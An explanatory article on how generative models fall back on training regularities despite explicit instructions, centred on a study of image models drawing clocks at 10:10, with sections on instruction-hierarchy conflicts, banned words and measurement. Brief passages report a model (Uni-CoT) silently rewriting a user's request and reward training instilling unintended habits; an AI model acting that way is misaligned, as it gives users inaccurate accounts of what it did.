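# When learned training regularities override explicit instructions in generative models

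## How a generative model is trained and how an instruction reaches it

A user asks an image generator for a watch showing 2:35. It returns a sharp, convincing picture of a watch showing 10:10.

Image generators are one kind of generative model, a class of programs that produce text, pictures, speech or robot movements in response to a request. These models learn from large collections of examples, and they sometimes return what was common in those examples even when the user has plainly asked for something else. In the watch example, the common pattern is a time of 10:10. Advertisers have set watches to that time for decades, and Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, presumes that the models learn the convention from their training photographs. A language model makes a comparable error when it answers an altered version of a famous puzzle with the solution to the original. These errors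 are hard to understand without some idea of what a model learns in training and in what form it receives a request.

### Pretraining

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes its aim as a neural network that approximates the probability distribution of its data, so that drawing from the network yields new examples that resemble the data. A probability distribution over pictures gives every possible picture a likelihood, which is fairly high for a plausible photograph of a watch and close to zero for coloured static. Developers don't have the true distribution of photographs, only a finite set of samples from it, so they adjust the network's parameters (the numbers, often billions, that determine its output) until its distribution fits those samples as well as they can manage.

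The usual measure of misfit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Minimising it is equivalent to maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the training examples most probable. Suppose, for example, that the data contain 100 photographs of watches, 90 showing 10:10 and 10 showing other times, and that the model has one parameter, q, the probability of drawing 10:10. The log-likelihood is 90 log q + 10 log(1 − q), which peaks at q = 0.9, so the best-fitting model draws 10:10 nine times in ten. This is the intended result, since the objective is to match the frequencies in the data. A training regularity is a pattern frequent enough in the data for the model to reproduce it.

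The same objective imposes an infinite penalty on a model that gives zero probability to something in the training data. If the data include watches showing 2:35, the model should therefore give them some small probability. So a model that nearly always draws watches at 10:10 may still be able to draw other times.

For text, developers make the problem manageable by predicting one small piece at a time. Chang and Bergen (2023), in *Language Model Behavior*, describe the steps. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of roughly 30,000 to 250,000 entries. The network turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and passes the embeddings through a stack of layers that mix them, so that the numbers for "bank" come to depend on whether "river" or "loan" stands nearby. At the end it outputs a probability for every entry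 in the vocabulary as the next token. Training compares this forecast with the token that really came next and nudges the parameters towards it, again and again, across an enormous amount of text. The probability of a whole passage is then a product:

p(passage) = p(first token) × p(second token | first) × p(third token | first two) × …

The vertical bar means "given" and marks a conditional probability, the probability of one thing among only those cases where another is true. For example, the word "salt" is rare in English overall but much more common in sentences that begin "please pass the".

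### From noise to a picture

Many image generators use diffusion, a method in which a network learns to remove noise; the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) names Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2 as examples. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LLaDA-Image*, document a closely related model in unusual detail. Training takes a picture in compressed form, x, and a field of random noise, z, and blends them:

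blend = (1 − t)x + tz

Here t runs from 0, the clean picture, to 1, pure noise. The network receives the blend, the value of t and an encoded description of the content, and predicts z − x, the direction from the picture to the noise. The training penalty is the squared error of that prediction. To generate a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and repeatedly moves a small step opposite to the predicted direction. The full version of LLaDA-Image takes 50 steps and a faster version takes two to four. In the later stages of training, Chen and colleagues concentrate on the noisy end of the range, because the picture's structure is not yet fixed there and an early error carries through every later step. The angle of a watch's hands may well be set in those early steps, though they did not test clocks.

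A text encoder turns the prompt into embeddings, which the denoising network uses at every step. In LLaDA-Image, a model that handles both text and images encodes the prompt, and a small connector translates the result. The encoded prompt then passes through every layer of the denoiser alongside the partly denoised image. *Think-Then-Generate* (2026) adds a stage in which a language model reasons about the user's prompt and writes a refined version. The denoiser receives only the embedding of that version. Researchers call all these methods conditioning, which means making the output depend on an input such as a prompt or a reference image. Commercial services can add further processing. Cazzaniga accessed his models through two such services and could not see what they did to his prompts.

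So the model receives "2:35" as a pattern of numbers, which helps only if training has tied that pattern to a pair of angles. In *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026) argue that language conveys content, appearance and setting well but is an unreliable way to specify exact numbers and geometry.

LLaDA-Image shows that a model can learn a lot about how things look before it is trained on any captions. More than 90% of its roughly 220 million training samples were images alone. In the image-only stages, the network learned to generate a picture from a partly masked encoding of the same picture. Captions came later, with the stated purpose of attaching words to visual knowledge the model already had. This order is unusual; Chen and colleagues describe the prevailing method as pairing pictures with captions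 from the start. With either method, captions omit details. A photograph captioned "steel watch on a wooden table" helps the model learn where a watch's hands go, but it doesn't link their position to any word.

### What a prompt does

After pretraining, a model generates an output by sampling from p(output | prompt), which means drawing one at random, with likelier outputs drawn more often. *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) uses the notation p(x₀ | c) for images, where x₀ is the image and c is the condition. In an image model, much of the randomness comes from the starting noise. A language model draws a token, appends it to the text and computes a new distribution for the next token.

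Chang and Bergen list several ways of making that draw. The software can always take the most probable token, draw at random with a "temperature" setting that flattens or sharpens the odds, or restrict the draw to a few leading candidates. The choice affects whether an instruction appears to have worked. If an instruction raises the right token's probability from 5% to 45% and the habitual token still has 55%, a system that always takes the most probable token will still produce the habitual one, while a system that draws at random will produce the right one almost half the time.

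An ordinary clock-drawing program takes an hour and a minute as inputs and computes the angles of the hands from them, so an input of 2:35 cannot produce a clock showing 10:10. A generative model has no separate inputs for the hour and minute. Its prompt is one of the things that shape the probability distribution it samples from. A good prompt shifts probability towards what the user wants, but the size of the shift depends on what training has linked to the prompt's words. Basic sampling also doesn't check the finished picture against the request unless developers add a step to do so.

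In pretrained language models, an instruction can change the probability of a response without determining what the model writes. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, by Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, reports that these models assign a higher probability to a good answer to the given instruction than to a good answer to an unrelated one. But they assign an even higher probability to quite different text, and when they generate text, they mostly produce more questions or stray formatting.

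### Training a model to follow instructions

Developers close this gap in post-training, the stages after pretraining. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main post-training methods.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers. Each example pairs a prompt x with an answer y, often from a human expert. Training adjusts the parameters to minimise the average of −log p(y | x), which makes the example answers more probable given their prompts. Next-token prediction uses the same kind of calculation, but here the dataset is small and carefully chosen.

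Reinforcement learning supplies no answer to copy. The model generates its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training raises the expected score. The reward may come from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right, or from a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer; in that case the method goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback. A common version maximises

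reward − β × (divergence from a reference model)

where the divergence is again Kullback–Leibler and β sets its weight. The penalty keeps the model from straying too far from an earlier checkpoint, mainly for the sake of stability. It also gives the regularities of that earlier checkpoint a way to persist. Image models can pass through the same stages: the training sequence of *SeFi-Image* (2026) runs from pretraining through supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning.

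Much of the link between request and answer seems to come from pretraining, with fine-tuning bringing it out. Hewitt and colleagues cite an earlier result that about 78% of the tokens chosen by an instruction-following model would also have been the pretrained model's first choice, and about 92% would have been among its top three. They warn against reading too much into these figures; two models can agree on most choices and still differ on the hard ones. They also fine-tuned language models on answers alone, so that the training could not teach which answer belongs to which request. These models still followed instructions, and they won more than 40% of comparisons against conventionally tuned models, while untuned models won fewer than 10%. The experiments used models of about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

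Each stage of post-training also adds regularities. Fine-tuning on example answers teaches the model their length, tone and recurring phrases along with their content. Rewards can also reinforce unintended habits. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the frequent goblins and gremlins in ChatGPT's metaphors to a reward meant for one optional "Nerdy" personality. The reward unintentionally gave high scores to metaphors containing such creatures, and the habit then spread to answers given without that personality.

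### The forms an instruction can take

A chatbot's model usually receives other text along with the user's message. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the Claude apps begin every conversation with a system prompt, text that supplies current information and encourages certain behaviour, such as discussing topics factually. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes a conversation as a list of messages and gives system messages more authority than those from the application's developer, which in turn have more authority than the user's. Software converts the messages into tokens before the model receives them. The model follows this ranking only to the extent that training has taught it to, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match the *Model Spec*.

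A user can also instruct a model by putting sample inputs and outputs, called in-context examples, in the prompt. Chang and Bergen give a range of one to a hundred examples. The model can learn a task from them without any change to its parameters.

Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers fine-tune these models on examples whose targets are a written rationale followed by the final answer, so that the answer depends on both the prompt and the rationale.

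Vision-language models take images and text as input and reply in text. A user might show one a clock and ask for the time. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *It's Time to Get It Right* that these models do worse at this task than their general record would suggest. Robot policies that accept language turn camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" into movements. Developers commonly train these policies on recorded demonstrations, so the policies can learn habits from those recordings, much as generative models can from advertising photographs of watches.

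### Defaults and instructions

A prompt never specifies every detail of the output. If someone asks for a photograph of three clocks without specifying a time, the model still has to put the hands somewhere, and whatever it produces is its default. Anyone can measure a default by leaving the instruction out and counting how often each result appears.

The word "default" has a second, easily confused meaning. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes defaults as "overridable starting points", behaviour that the company has chosen for cases where the user states no preference. A measured default is what the model does, whether or not anyone chose it.

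Cazzaniga's test shows a default alongside an instruction. Cazzaniga requested three clocks in each picture and, when specifying times in the prompt, used 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20.

| Prompt | 20 current image models together | MAI Image 2.5 | GPT 2.5 Flare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent about the time | 74% of dials at 10:10 | 27 of 27 dials at 10:10 | 6 of 27 dials at 10:10 |
| Names the times in digits | 25% of dials at 10:10 | 27 of 27 dials at 10:10 | 27 of 27 dials at the requested times |

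A dial at 10:10 is an error only in the lower row, where the prompt named a time, even if it looks the same as a dial in the upper row. MAI Image 2.5 gave the same hand positions whether or not the prompt named a time. GPT 2.5 Flare drew every requested time, but its default was weak to begin with. A strong default does not always override an instruction, however. In the same test, Seedream 5 Pro put 24 of 27 dials at 10:10 when the prompt named no time, but drew all 27 correctly when the prompt gave the times in digits.

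## What counts as an override, and what does not

A generated clock can show the wrong time for many reasons. The model may be unable to draw the requested time, or the hands may land somewhere that has nothing to do with 10:10. The term "override" is narrower. It means that the output follows the model's default although the user explicitly asked for something else, and although the model registered the request and could have met it. Four conditions have to hold:

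1. The model has a measurable default.
2. The instruction clearly asks for something else.
3. The model registered the instruction and can produce the alternative.
4. The output goes to the default and does not scatter across other errors.

### Evidence for each condition

Measuring a model's default, as Cazzaniga did for clocks, is the easy part, but skipping it can mislead. With no time in the prompt, Ideogram 4.5 set only 2 of 54 dials to 10:10 on one of the two platforms tested. When the prompt gave the times in digits, none of 18 images showed all three clocks correctly. The model had almost no 10:10 default to return to, but in a table of scores these failures would look like overrides.

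Researchers can test whether an instruction is clear by checking whether people agree on what it asks for. For *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a public contest to find tasks on which language models do worse as they get larger. Paid workers answered at least 50 examples from each of the 11 winning tasks, and on seven of the tasks they matched the intended answer every time.

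To show that models return to a default, researchers must sort the errors as well as count them. When prompts gave the times in digits, the 20 current models that Cazzaniga tested got 309 of 540 dials wrong. Of those, 136 (44%) showed 10:10. The rest included 26 dials with the hour and minute hands swapped, 14 with the hands overlapping and 123 with some other error. If the hands had been placed at random, only about 1% of dials would have landed in the range that Cazzaniga counted as 10:10, so the models do favour the default, but more than half of the wrong dials were not overrides.

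The hardest part of identifying an override is showing that the model registered the instruction and can produce the alternative. Ability is easier to show, because an experimenter can try to get the right output another way. When Cazzaniga attached a drawing of three dials with the hands in the right places, MAI Image 2.5 went from 0 to 9 fully correct images out of 9. This shows that the model can draw a clock at 2:35, but not that it can work out the angles from the digits, because the drawing supplied them. Nano Banana 2 Lite passes that stricter test. It put 24 of 27 dials at 10:10 by default, but it drew all the requested times in 2 of 9 images when given only the digits.

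Outputs rarely reveal whether a model registered an instruction. In six images from Cazzaniga's pilot run, the hands stayed at 10:10 but the requested time appeared as text on the dial, for example in a date window, so the request had clearly affected the picture, at least as a string of characters. MAI Image 2.5 returned completely to the default, so its pictures can't show whether it registered the request. Finding out would take other evidence, such as traces of the instruction inside the network.

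### Similar failures with other causes

Krea 2 drew no fully correct image in Cazzaniga's test, even with the drawing attached. Inability is the simplest explanation, although the model also has a strong 10:10 default. The cause is less clear in *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025), where the experimenter asked for an airplane with eagle's wings and got one with both kinds of wings. Two further prompts specified that the eagle's wings should replace the ordinary ones, but the last picture still had both. Either a strong tendency to draw airplanes with their usual wings or an inability to draw the combination would explain this.

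An ambiguous request can also produce what looks like an override. One of the contest tasks asks for six symbols alternating between A and B "but ending unexpectedly". After A, B, A, B, A, the intended sixth symbol is another A. Most of the larger models scored zero. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that "unexpected" is underspecified, though people had no trouble with it. An instruction to end with two As would remove the ambiguity.

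A factual error is not an override if no instruction conflicts with the learned regularity behind it. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia may be repeating a common association, but nobody told it to depart from that association. The same applies to errors of logic. Given "If John has a pet, then John has a dog" and the fact that John has no dog, many larger models in the contest rejected the valid conclusion that John has no pet. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the models learned a common human mistake from their training text. A training regularity may well explain the error, but the prompt didn't ask for anything that conflicts with it.

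A refusal differs from an override because the instruction triggers it, whereas an override occurs despite the instruction. The two can look alike because in both cases the user doesn't get what they asked for. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new AI image capabilities are genuinely amazing*, the reviewer found that ChatGPT refused to remove a watermark from a photograph but changed the backgrounds of other pictures, so refusing is not its default for photo editing. That refusal concerned copyright, but refusals taught for safety have the same structure.

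A model can also follow the user too readily. *Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) includes a test in which the user asks the model to tilt the second wine glass from the right in a picture that contains only one glass. The model BAGEL planned the edit as if the second glass existed. Another model, Uni-CoT, changed the request to "the wine glass" without saying so. BAGEL's error is the opposite of an override, because the model followed the prompt even though the picture contradicted it.

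Finally, a generator may copy a particular training item. Cazzaniga distinguishes copying a single image from producing a recurrent pose such as 10:10. A copied photograph would probably include the original's strap, shadows and background, but the 10:10 pose appeared on wristwatches, wall clocks and alarm clocks in settings that the prompts had specified. In text, copying and override can coincide. For example, a contest task asks for a quote that ends in "heavy" and supplies the opening "Absence makes the heart grow". A model that writes "fonder" is reproducing a phrase from its training data word for word, and may also be overriding the instruction.

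### When two instructions conflict

Sometimes the output violates one instruction because it satisfies another. Geng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Control Illusion*, tested whether language models respect the ranking that puts system messages above user messages. They took 100 writing tasks, such as a blog post about a trip to Japan, and six pairs of constraints that cannot both hold:

- English or French
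- all capitals or all lowercase
- at least 300 words or fewer than 50
- at least 10 sentences or fewer than 5
- include certain keywords or avoid them
- use the word "like" at least five times or less than twice.

Each constraint in a pair took priority in turn, which gave 1,200 test items. In the basic set-up, the system message contained the priority constraint, and the user message contained the task and the opposing constraint. Software could check every result.

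| Model | Followed a constraint given alone | Followed the priority constraint in a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 82.5–86.4% | 9.6% |
| Llama-8B | 74.8–80.3% | 10.1% |
| Llama-70B | 84.2–89.9% | 16.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79.6–84.2% | 29.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.1–85.4% | 45.8% |
| GPT-4o | 85.7–90.8% | 40.8% |

The middle column gives the results for short and more elaborate prompts, and the last column averages over both prompt types and three ways of dividing the text between the messages. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system message helped some models, but the best result was only 63.8%, from GPT-4o on short prompts. Models rarely pointed out the contradiction. Llama-70B did so most often, in 20.3% of responses. All six models are now old, so the percentages matter less than the experiment's design.

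These failures are not overrides merely because the model disobeyed the system message. A model that writes French because the user asked for French has followed an instruction, just not the one with priority. But defaults can help to settle such conflicts, and Geng and colleagues measured that too. They put both constraints in the user's message with no ranking and calculated

constraint bias = (R₁ − R₂) / (R₁ + R₂)

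where R₁ is the share of responses that satisfied only one constraint and R₂ the share that satisfied only the other. A score of 0 means no preference, and 1 or −1 means that the model always went the same way. All six models preferred lowercase to capitals, more sentences to fewer, and avoiding the keywords to including them. Geng and colleagues suggest that the preference for lowercase reflects how much of the training text is in lowercase.

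Suppose the system message contains an instruction to write in capitals, the user asks for lowercase, and the model writes in lowercase. It may be giving the user's message more weight, or it may be following its default. Swapping the two instructions helps distinguish these explanations. If the model writes in lowercase again, the default is probably the cause, even though the second response appears to obey the system message.

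Whether GPT-4o mini followed a constraint also depended on the source the prompt gave for it. Among responses that satisfied exactly one of the two constraints, the model followed the system message's constraint 47.5% of the time. When a single user message attributed one constraint to a majority, such as 90% of surveyed experts, and the other to a minority, the model followed the majority's constraint 77.8% of the time.

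### Misspellings and odd puzzle conditions

The definition is harder to apply when a model silently corrects a misspelling that it should have kept. A contest task called Resisting Correction tells a language model to repeat a sentence containing an error, such as "prios" for "priors". Larger models corrected the error more often than smaller ones. The instruction is clear, and removing it would let anyone confirm the model's default behavior. But McKenzie and colleagues compared only the probabilities of "prios" and "priors", so we can't tell from the results whether a model writing freely would correct the spelling or make some other error.

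*Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) examined free output from vision-language models that transcribe documents. The researchers scrambled letters within words ("sdanartd" for "standard"), rendered the text as page images and sorted the errors that 15 systems made on the altered words. For Qwen3.5-4B, 27% of these errors restored the original word, while 52% were slips within two characters of the printed text. Gemini 3 Flash never restored the original. In a separate test of single words, the related model Qwen3-VL-4B copied 69% of scrambled words exactly and restored 5%. It also directed more attention to a scrambled word than to the same word spelled correctly, up to about twice as much in one layer.

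The model can copy misspellings and responds to them internally, but sometimes returns to the usual spelling anyway. It registered the misspelling, but had no instruction to keep it. Lee and colleagues asked it only to extract all the text because they wanted to see what the models would do by themselves. A human typist might fix a typo under the same instruction. A full demonstration needs to combine the clear instruction from *Inverse Scaling* with the sorted errors from Lee and colleagues in one experiment.

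A language model may also treat an odd condition in a puzzle as a typing error and solve the familiar version. If its written reasoning mentions the condition, the model has registered it, and the familiar solution can be confirmed as its default. But people do make typing errors, so the instruction may not have been clear.

### The full wine glass

An image generator asked for a wine glass filled to the brim may draw one that is half full. Rapidata's *Fine-Tuning Stable Diffusion to Generate Full Wine Glasses*, a company blog post from July 2025, compares several generators on the prompt "completely full wine glass". Flux and Gemini 2.5 Flash failed. GPT-4o drew glasses that were almost full and sometimes full to the brim. Windows Central's *ChatGPT's new image-generation tool is impressive* (2025) had reported this improvement that spring. Rapidata attributes the failures to training data,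 since few photographs online show a completely full wine glass.

Although "a full glass of wine" might mean a normal serving, "filled to the brim" is a clear instruction. Rapidata got similar results with that wording and with "completely full". A default fill level is plausible, but Rapidata didn't publish a count of fill levels for prompts that don't specify one.

It is less certain that the model was able to draw a full glass of wine. Rapidata found it easier to get a glass full of beer than a glass full of wine. In one training run, Stable Diffusion learned to fill the glass, but the liquid looked more like beer. This suggests that the model could draw a full glass but had trouble combining "full" with "wine". In a more successful run, Rapidata trained Stable Diffusion on people's choices between pairs of the model's own pictures, and the glasses became fuller. This shows that the model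 could learn to draw fuller glasses, but not whether it could draw them before training.

A study of empty objects offers better evidence that a model can produce the alternative. Chen, Chakka and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Improving Physical Object State Representation in Text-to-Image Generative Systems*, found the reverse problem, in which a prompt for a kitchen counter without any food produced a counter covered in food. They point out that captions seldom mention what is missing from a picture. To build a training set, they generated many pictures of empty objects with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and kept about 7,600 that passed an automatic check, so the model could produce the alternative at least some of the time. In their main test, it did so for 38% of prompts before fine-tuning and 54% afterwards. Flux Dev, trained on the same pictures, rose from 19% to 56%.

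The requirement that the output revert to the default is also hard to apply to fill level. A clock at 10:10 is easy to classify as the default, but a glass can be filled to any level. If a generator normally fills glasses to 40% and the instruction raises that to 65%, the result is neither the default nor what the user wanted. Determining whether a half-full glass is an override or a partial success requires measuring fill levels with and without the instruction.

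### Banned words

A ban usually has to name the thing it forbids, and this can backfire. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts with one natural answer, such as "Spill the ___" (beans). Each prompt asked for exactly one English word. A second version added a ban on the natural answer. Rana measured the word's probability without the ban (P₀) and with it (P₁), and took the difference as the effect of the ban:

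ΔP = P₀ − P₁

A positive value means that the ban made the word less likely. The ban failed much more often where the model's habit was stronger. The banned word appeared in 5% of sampled answers where P₀ was below 0.2 and in 44% where P₀ was 0.8 or more.

Rana then looked at the model's most probable answer to each prompt and found the banned word in 624 of them. In 438 of these failures P₀ was at least 0.8, so the word was a strong default. The ban lowered its probability by an average of 0.19, compared with 0.90 in prompts of the same kind where the model complied. These cases fit the definition of an override fairly well, although some show little sign that the model registered the ban. In 62 other failures P₀ was below 0.2, and there the ban raised the word's probability by an average of 0.41. The model probably wouldn't have written the word if the prompt had not mentioned it. This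 is priming, not an override, because the word was not the default.

The ban raised the word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. Part of that gap follows from how Rana defined failure, since a word is unlikely to be the top answer unless P₁ is high. The ban can also conflict with the task itself. "The capital of France is ___" has one correct answer, so a ban on "Paris" forces the model to choose between obeying the ban and answering correctly. Some of these failures therefore resemble the conflicts between instructions that Geng and colleagues studied.

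When a task leaves a model more freedom, naming the forbidden words can help a great deal. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had two models play Taboo, where a player describes a word without using a list of related words, with 194 Italian cards. Gemma 3 4B avoided all the forbidden words and their close relatives in 34.0% of its descriptions when the prompt left out the list, and in 91.2% when the prompt included it. There are many ways to describe a word, so a player can avoid the forbidden words and still describe the target word. When the researchers instead suppressed the forbidden concepts inside Gemma without naming them in the prompt, only 55.7% of descriptions complied.

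Banning a word also puts that word into the prompt. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) separates the effect of a message's meaning from the effect of the words it contains in a related problem, where small language-model agents repeat a command after seeing it fail. A clearer error message should help if the agent misunderstands the original one. If the presence of the command prompts the repetition, rewording can't help, and developers have to remove the command's text or block it during generation. Rana suggests bans that don't name the word, such as a ban on mentioning any cities, but did not test them.

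### Does "override" imply a decision?

None of the four conditions for an override requires that a model weighed the instruction against its habits and preferred the habits. The word can suggest this because a manager who overrides a rule knows the rule and chooses to set it aside. Registering an instruction means only that it left some detectable trace in the output or in the network's internal activity.

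Read neutrally, "override" describes a pattern in outputs. The model produces the default when the prompt doesn't specify an output, still produces it when the prompt asks for something else, and produces the alternative with a different prompt or some other aid. Many mechanisms could cause this pattern, including a weak link between the words "2:35" and the angles of the clock hands. The literature also uses the term inconsistently. Rana reserves "override failure" for cases where banning a word lowered its probability by more than 0.1 and the model wrote it anyway. McKenzie and colleagues use the verb in the opposite direction, for an instruction that should override a model's priors.

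Under the neutral reading, one picture of a watch at 10:10 cannot establish an override, because the claim is about how a model behaves over many outputs, with and without the instruction. This reading also leaves open whether the model has anything like a goal. That question matters in discussions of goal misgeneralization, where a trained system competently pursues a goal its developers did not intend.

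## How to measure an override: clocks at ten past ten

Clocks are easier to score than most defaults because a given time has one correct hand position, whereas people can disagree about whether a glass is full or a portrait looks typical. At 2:35 the hour hand is 77.5° clockwise from the 12 and the minute hand is at 210°, whatever the clock looks like. At 10:10 the hands are at 305° and 60°. Cazzaniga used clocks to measure how often image models return to 10:10 and which kinds of request move them away from it.

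### Why advertisers show 10:10

*Why Is 10 Past 10 the Default Setting for Clocks and Watches* (Karim, Lützenkirchen and colleagues, 2017) dates the 10:10 convention to the 1950s. In the 1920s and 1930s, advertisements almost always showed 8:20. Both times are symmetrical and leave the maker's logo uncovered, but 10:10 resembles a smile and 8:20 a frown.

To test whether the resemblance matters, the researchers photographed 20 watches at 10:10, 8:20 and 11:30 and showed all 60 pictures to 46 people. Participants reported more pleasure from watches set to 10:10 than from those set to the other two times. They were also less reluctant to buy a watch set to 10:10 than one set to 11:30, but the difference between 10:10 and 8:20 narrowly missed statistical significance. None of them noticed that the watches showed only three times. In a second experiment, 23 people rated 10:10 as much more like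 a smiling face than the other two settings.

Karim and colleagues acknowledge that, instead of responding to a smile, people may simply prefer lines that point upwards or an arrangement of the hands they have seen in many advertisements. The reason makes little difference to what an image model learns, as long as photographers keep choosing the same time.

### The experiment

Cazzaniga generated the images on 7 October 2026 through Magnific and Higgsfield, two paid services that offer models from many companies. Every prompt asked for three identical clocks in a row, which were wristwatches, wall clocks or alarm clocks depending on the scene. The description of the clocks, setting, light and camera stayed the same, down to the length of the hands. Only the request about the time changed:

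- **No time:** the prompt left the time open.
- **Digits:** the prompt listed 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20 from left to right.
- **Words:** the prompt described each hand's position relative to the numerals. For 2:35, the hour hand pointed "seven twelfths of the way from the 2 to the 3" and the minute hand at the 7.
- **Words and drawing:** the prompt repeated the description and came with a drawing of three plain dials, to be used only for the angles of the hands.

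A script drew the dials, so no image model's learned biases could affect them. The order of the three times rotated between rounds, so 2:35, for example, was not always on the left.

All 52 Magnific models that accept text-only requests received the prompt that didn't specify a time. The 20 current models, the latest in each company's line, received every version in three rounds, which gave nine images per model and prompt. Only 18 of them received the drawing, because Recraft V4.1 and Mystic 2.5 don't accept a general reference image. Cazzaniga made one request for each combination and kept whatever came back. Picking the best of several attempts would have hidden some failures.

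Two AI models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, read the clocks. Neither was given the prompt, the times in it or the name of the model that had made the image. They reported where each hand pointed, and a script classified the dial from those positions. A dial counted as correct if the minute hand was within 5 minutes of the target and the hour hand within 0.6 of an hour. It counted as 10:10 if the hour hand pointed between 9.7 and 10.6 on the dial and the minute hand between 6 and 14 minutes. No dial could count as both, because these ranges don't overlap for any of the three requested times.

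The two readers classified 96% of the dials in the main study the same way. Where they disagreed, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash gave a third reading. Cazzaniga settled the remaining cases, which made up 20 of the 5,385 dials in the whole project.

### Digits, words and a drawing

With no time in the prompt, 67% of the images from the 52 models had all three clocks at 10:10. This default varied widely between models. Of the 32 older models, which drew only nine dials each, 12 put all nine at 10:10 and three put none there. Even versions of one product differed. The model that Magnific lists as "GPT" put all nine dials at 10:10 and GPT 1.5 put none there, so a default measured on one version may not hold for the next.

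The 20 current models gave these results:

| Prompt | All three clocks correct | All three clocks at 10:10 | Dials correct | Dials at 10:10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No time | no target | 69% | no target | 74% |
| Digits | 34% | 21% | 43% | 25% |
| Words | 30% | 18% | 46% | 22% |
| Words and drawing (18 models) | 75% | 2% | 83% | 5% |

Writing the time in digits had a large effect, but two thirds of the images still had at least one wrong clock. The failures were concentrated in particular models. If every clock had the same independent 43% chance of being correct, about 8% of images (0.43 × 0.43 × 0.43) would have had three correct clocks, but 34% did. Three models drew every requested time, and 11 never produced a fully correct image from digits.

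Describing the hands in words did not help. The share of fully correct images was 4 percentage points lower than with digits (95% confidence interval from 10 points lower to 1 point higher). Slightly more individual dials were correct, but the share with swapped hands rose from 5% to 8%. Güzelant and colleagues got a similar result with an older model, Stable Diffusion 2.1. It placed both hands within 6° of the requested time in fewer than 1% of images, whether the prompt gave the time in digits or described where the hands should point.

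The drawing helped a lot, though a little less than the 41-point gap in the table (34% to 75%), because those two figures cover different sets of models. Among the 18 models that could use the drawing, 61 of 162 images were fully correct with digits and 121 of 162 with the drawing, a gain of 37 points. Cazzaniga paired each digits image with the drawing image from the same model, scene and round, then resampled the pairs 4,000 times, which gave a 95% interval of 28 to 45 points for the gain. Resampling whole models gave a wider interval, 21 to 54 points, because images from one model tend to succeed or fail together. The wider interval is the better guide to how similar models might behave.

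The replication on Higgsfield used 12 of the same models and six rounds. All three clocks were correct in 54% of images with digits, 50% with words and 81% with the drawing. The same 12 models had scored 52%, 45% and 80% on Magnific. The results therefore don't seem to depend on one service's processing, though both sets come from the same models. The gain from the drawing was smaller in this group, at 22 points, because several models were already close to perfect with digits.

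The gap widened when Cazzaniga halved both tolerances and required both readers' positions to meet them. On Magnific, the share of fully correct images fell from 34% to 19% with digits but only from 75% to 69% with the drawing, because many of the successes with digits had been only approximately right.

### Three measures of an override

The dial counts give three measures that would work for any default, not just clocks. The first is the default rate, the share of outputs at the default when the prompt leaves the matter open. The second is the residual default rate, the share still there after an instruction has asked for something else. The third is the share of errors at the default, which covers only the outputs that got the instruction wrong. For the 20 current models with digits:

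default rate = 400 / 540 = 74%

residual default rate = 136 / 540 = 25%

share of errors at the default = 136 / 309 = 44%

The third figure has to be compared with chance, since some badly drawn clocks will show 10:10 by accident. The study's range for the hour hand covers 0.9 of the 12 hours on the dial, or 7.5%. The range for the minute hand covers 8 of 60 minutes, or 13.3%. If both hands landed at random and independently, they would fall in the two ranges together 7.5% × 13.3% = 1% of the time. A working clock stopped at a random moment would be in range for 8 of the 720 minutes in 12 hours, or 1.1%. At either rate, about three of the 309 wrong dials would show 10:10 by chance, compared with the 136 that did.

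Applied to all three kinds of request, the measures show that the drawing did more than reduce errors across the board:

| Prompt | Residual default rate | Wrong dials | Share of errors at the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 25% | 309 of 540 | 44% |
| Words | 22% | 290 of 540 | 41% |
| Words and drawing | 5% | 83 of 486 | 28% |

With the drawing, returns to 10:10 fell faster than other mistakes. Leaving two models out of the last row doesn't explain this, because their 10:10 default was weaker than average.

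Averages over many models can mislead. MAI Image 2.5, Flux.2 Max and Flux.2 Pro drew every dial at 10:10 when the prompt gave the time in digits. Those three models account for 81 of the 136 dials still at the default. Without them, the residual default rate is 12% (55 of 459 dials) and the share of errors at the default is 24% (55 of 228). That share is still far above chance, but about three quarters of the wrong dials from the other 17 models were not overrides.

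Average error is even less informative. Güzelant and colleagues tested four pretrained models on 48 clock times, spaced 15 minutes apart, and found that the hands were off by about 90° on average. Placing the hands at random would give the same average. Drawing 10:10 every time would too, because the test included the opposite of every requested hand position, and a fixed hand's errors for two opposite positions add up to 180°. Only the distribution of the drawn times can distinguish a fixed habit from scattered mistakes.

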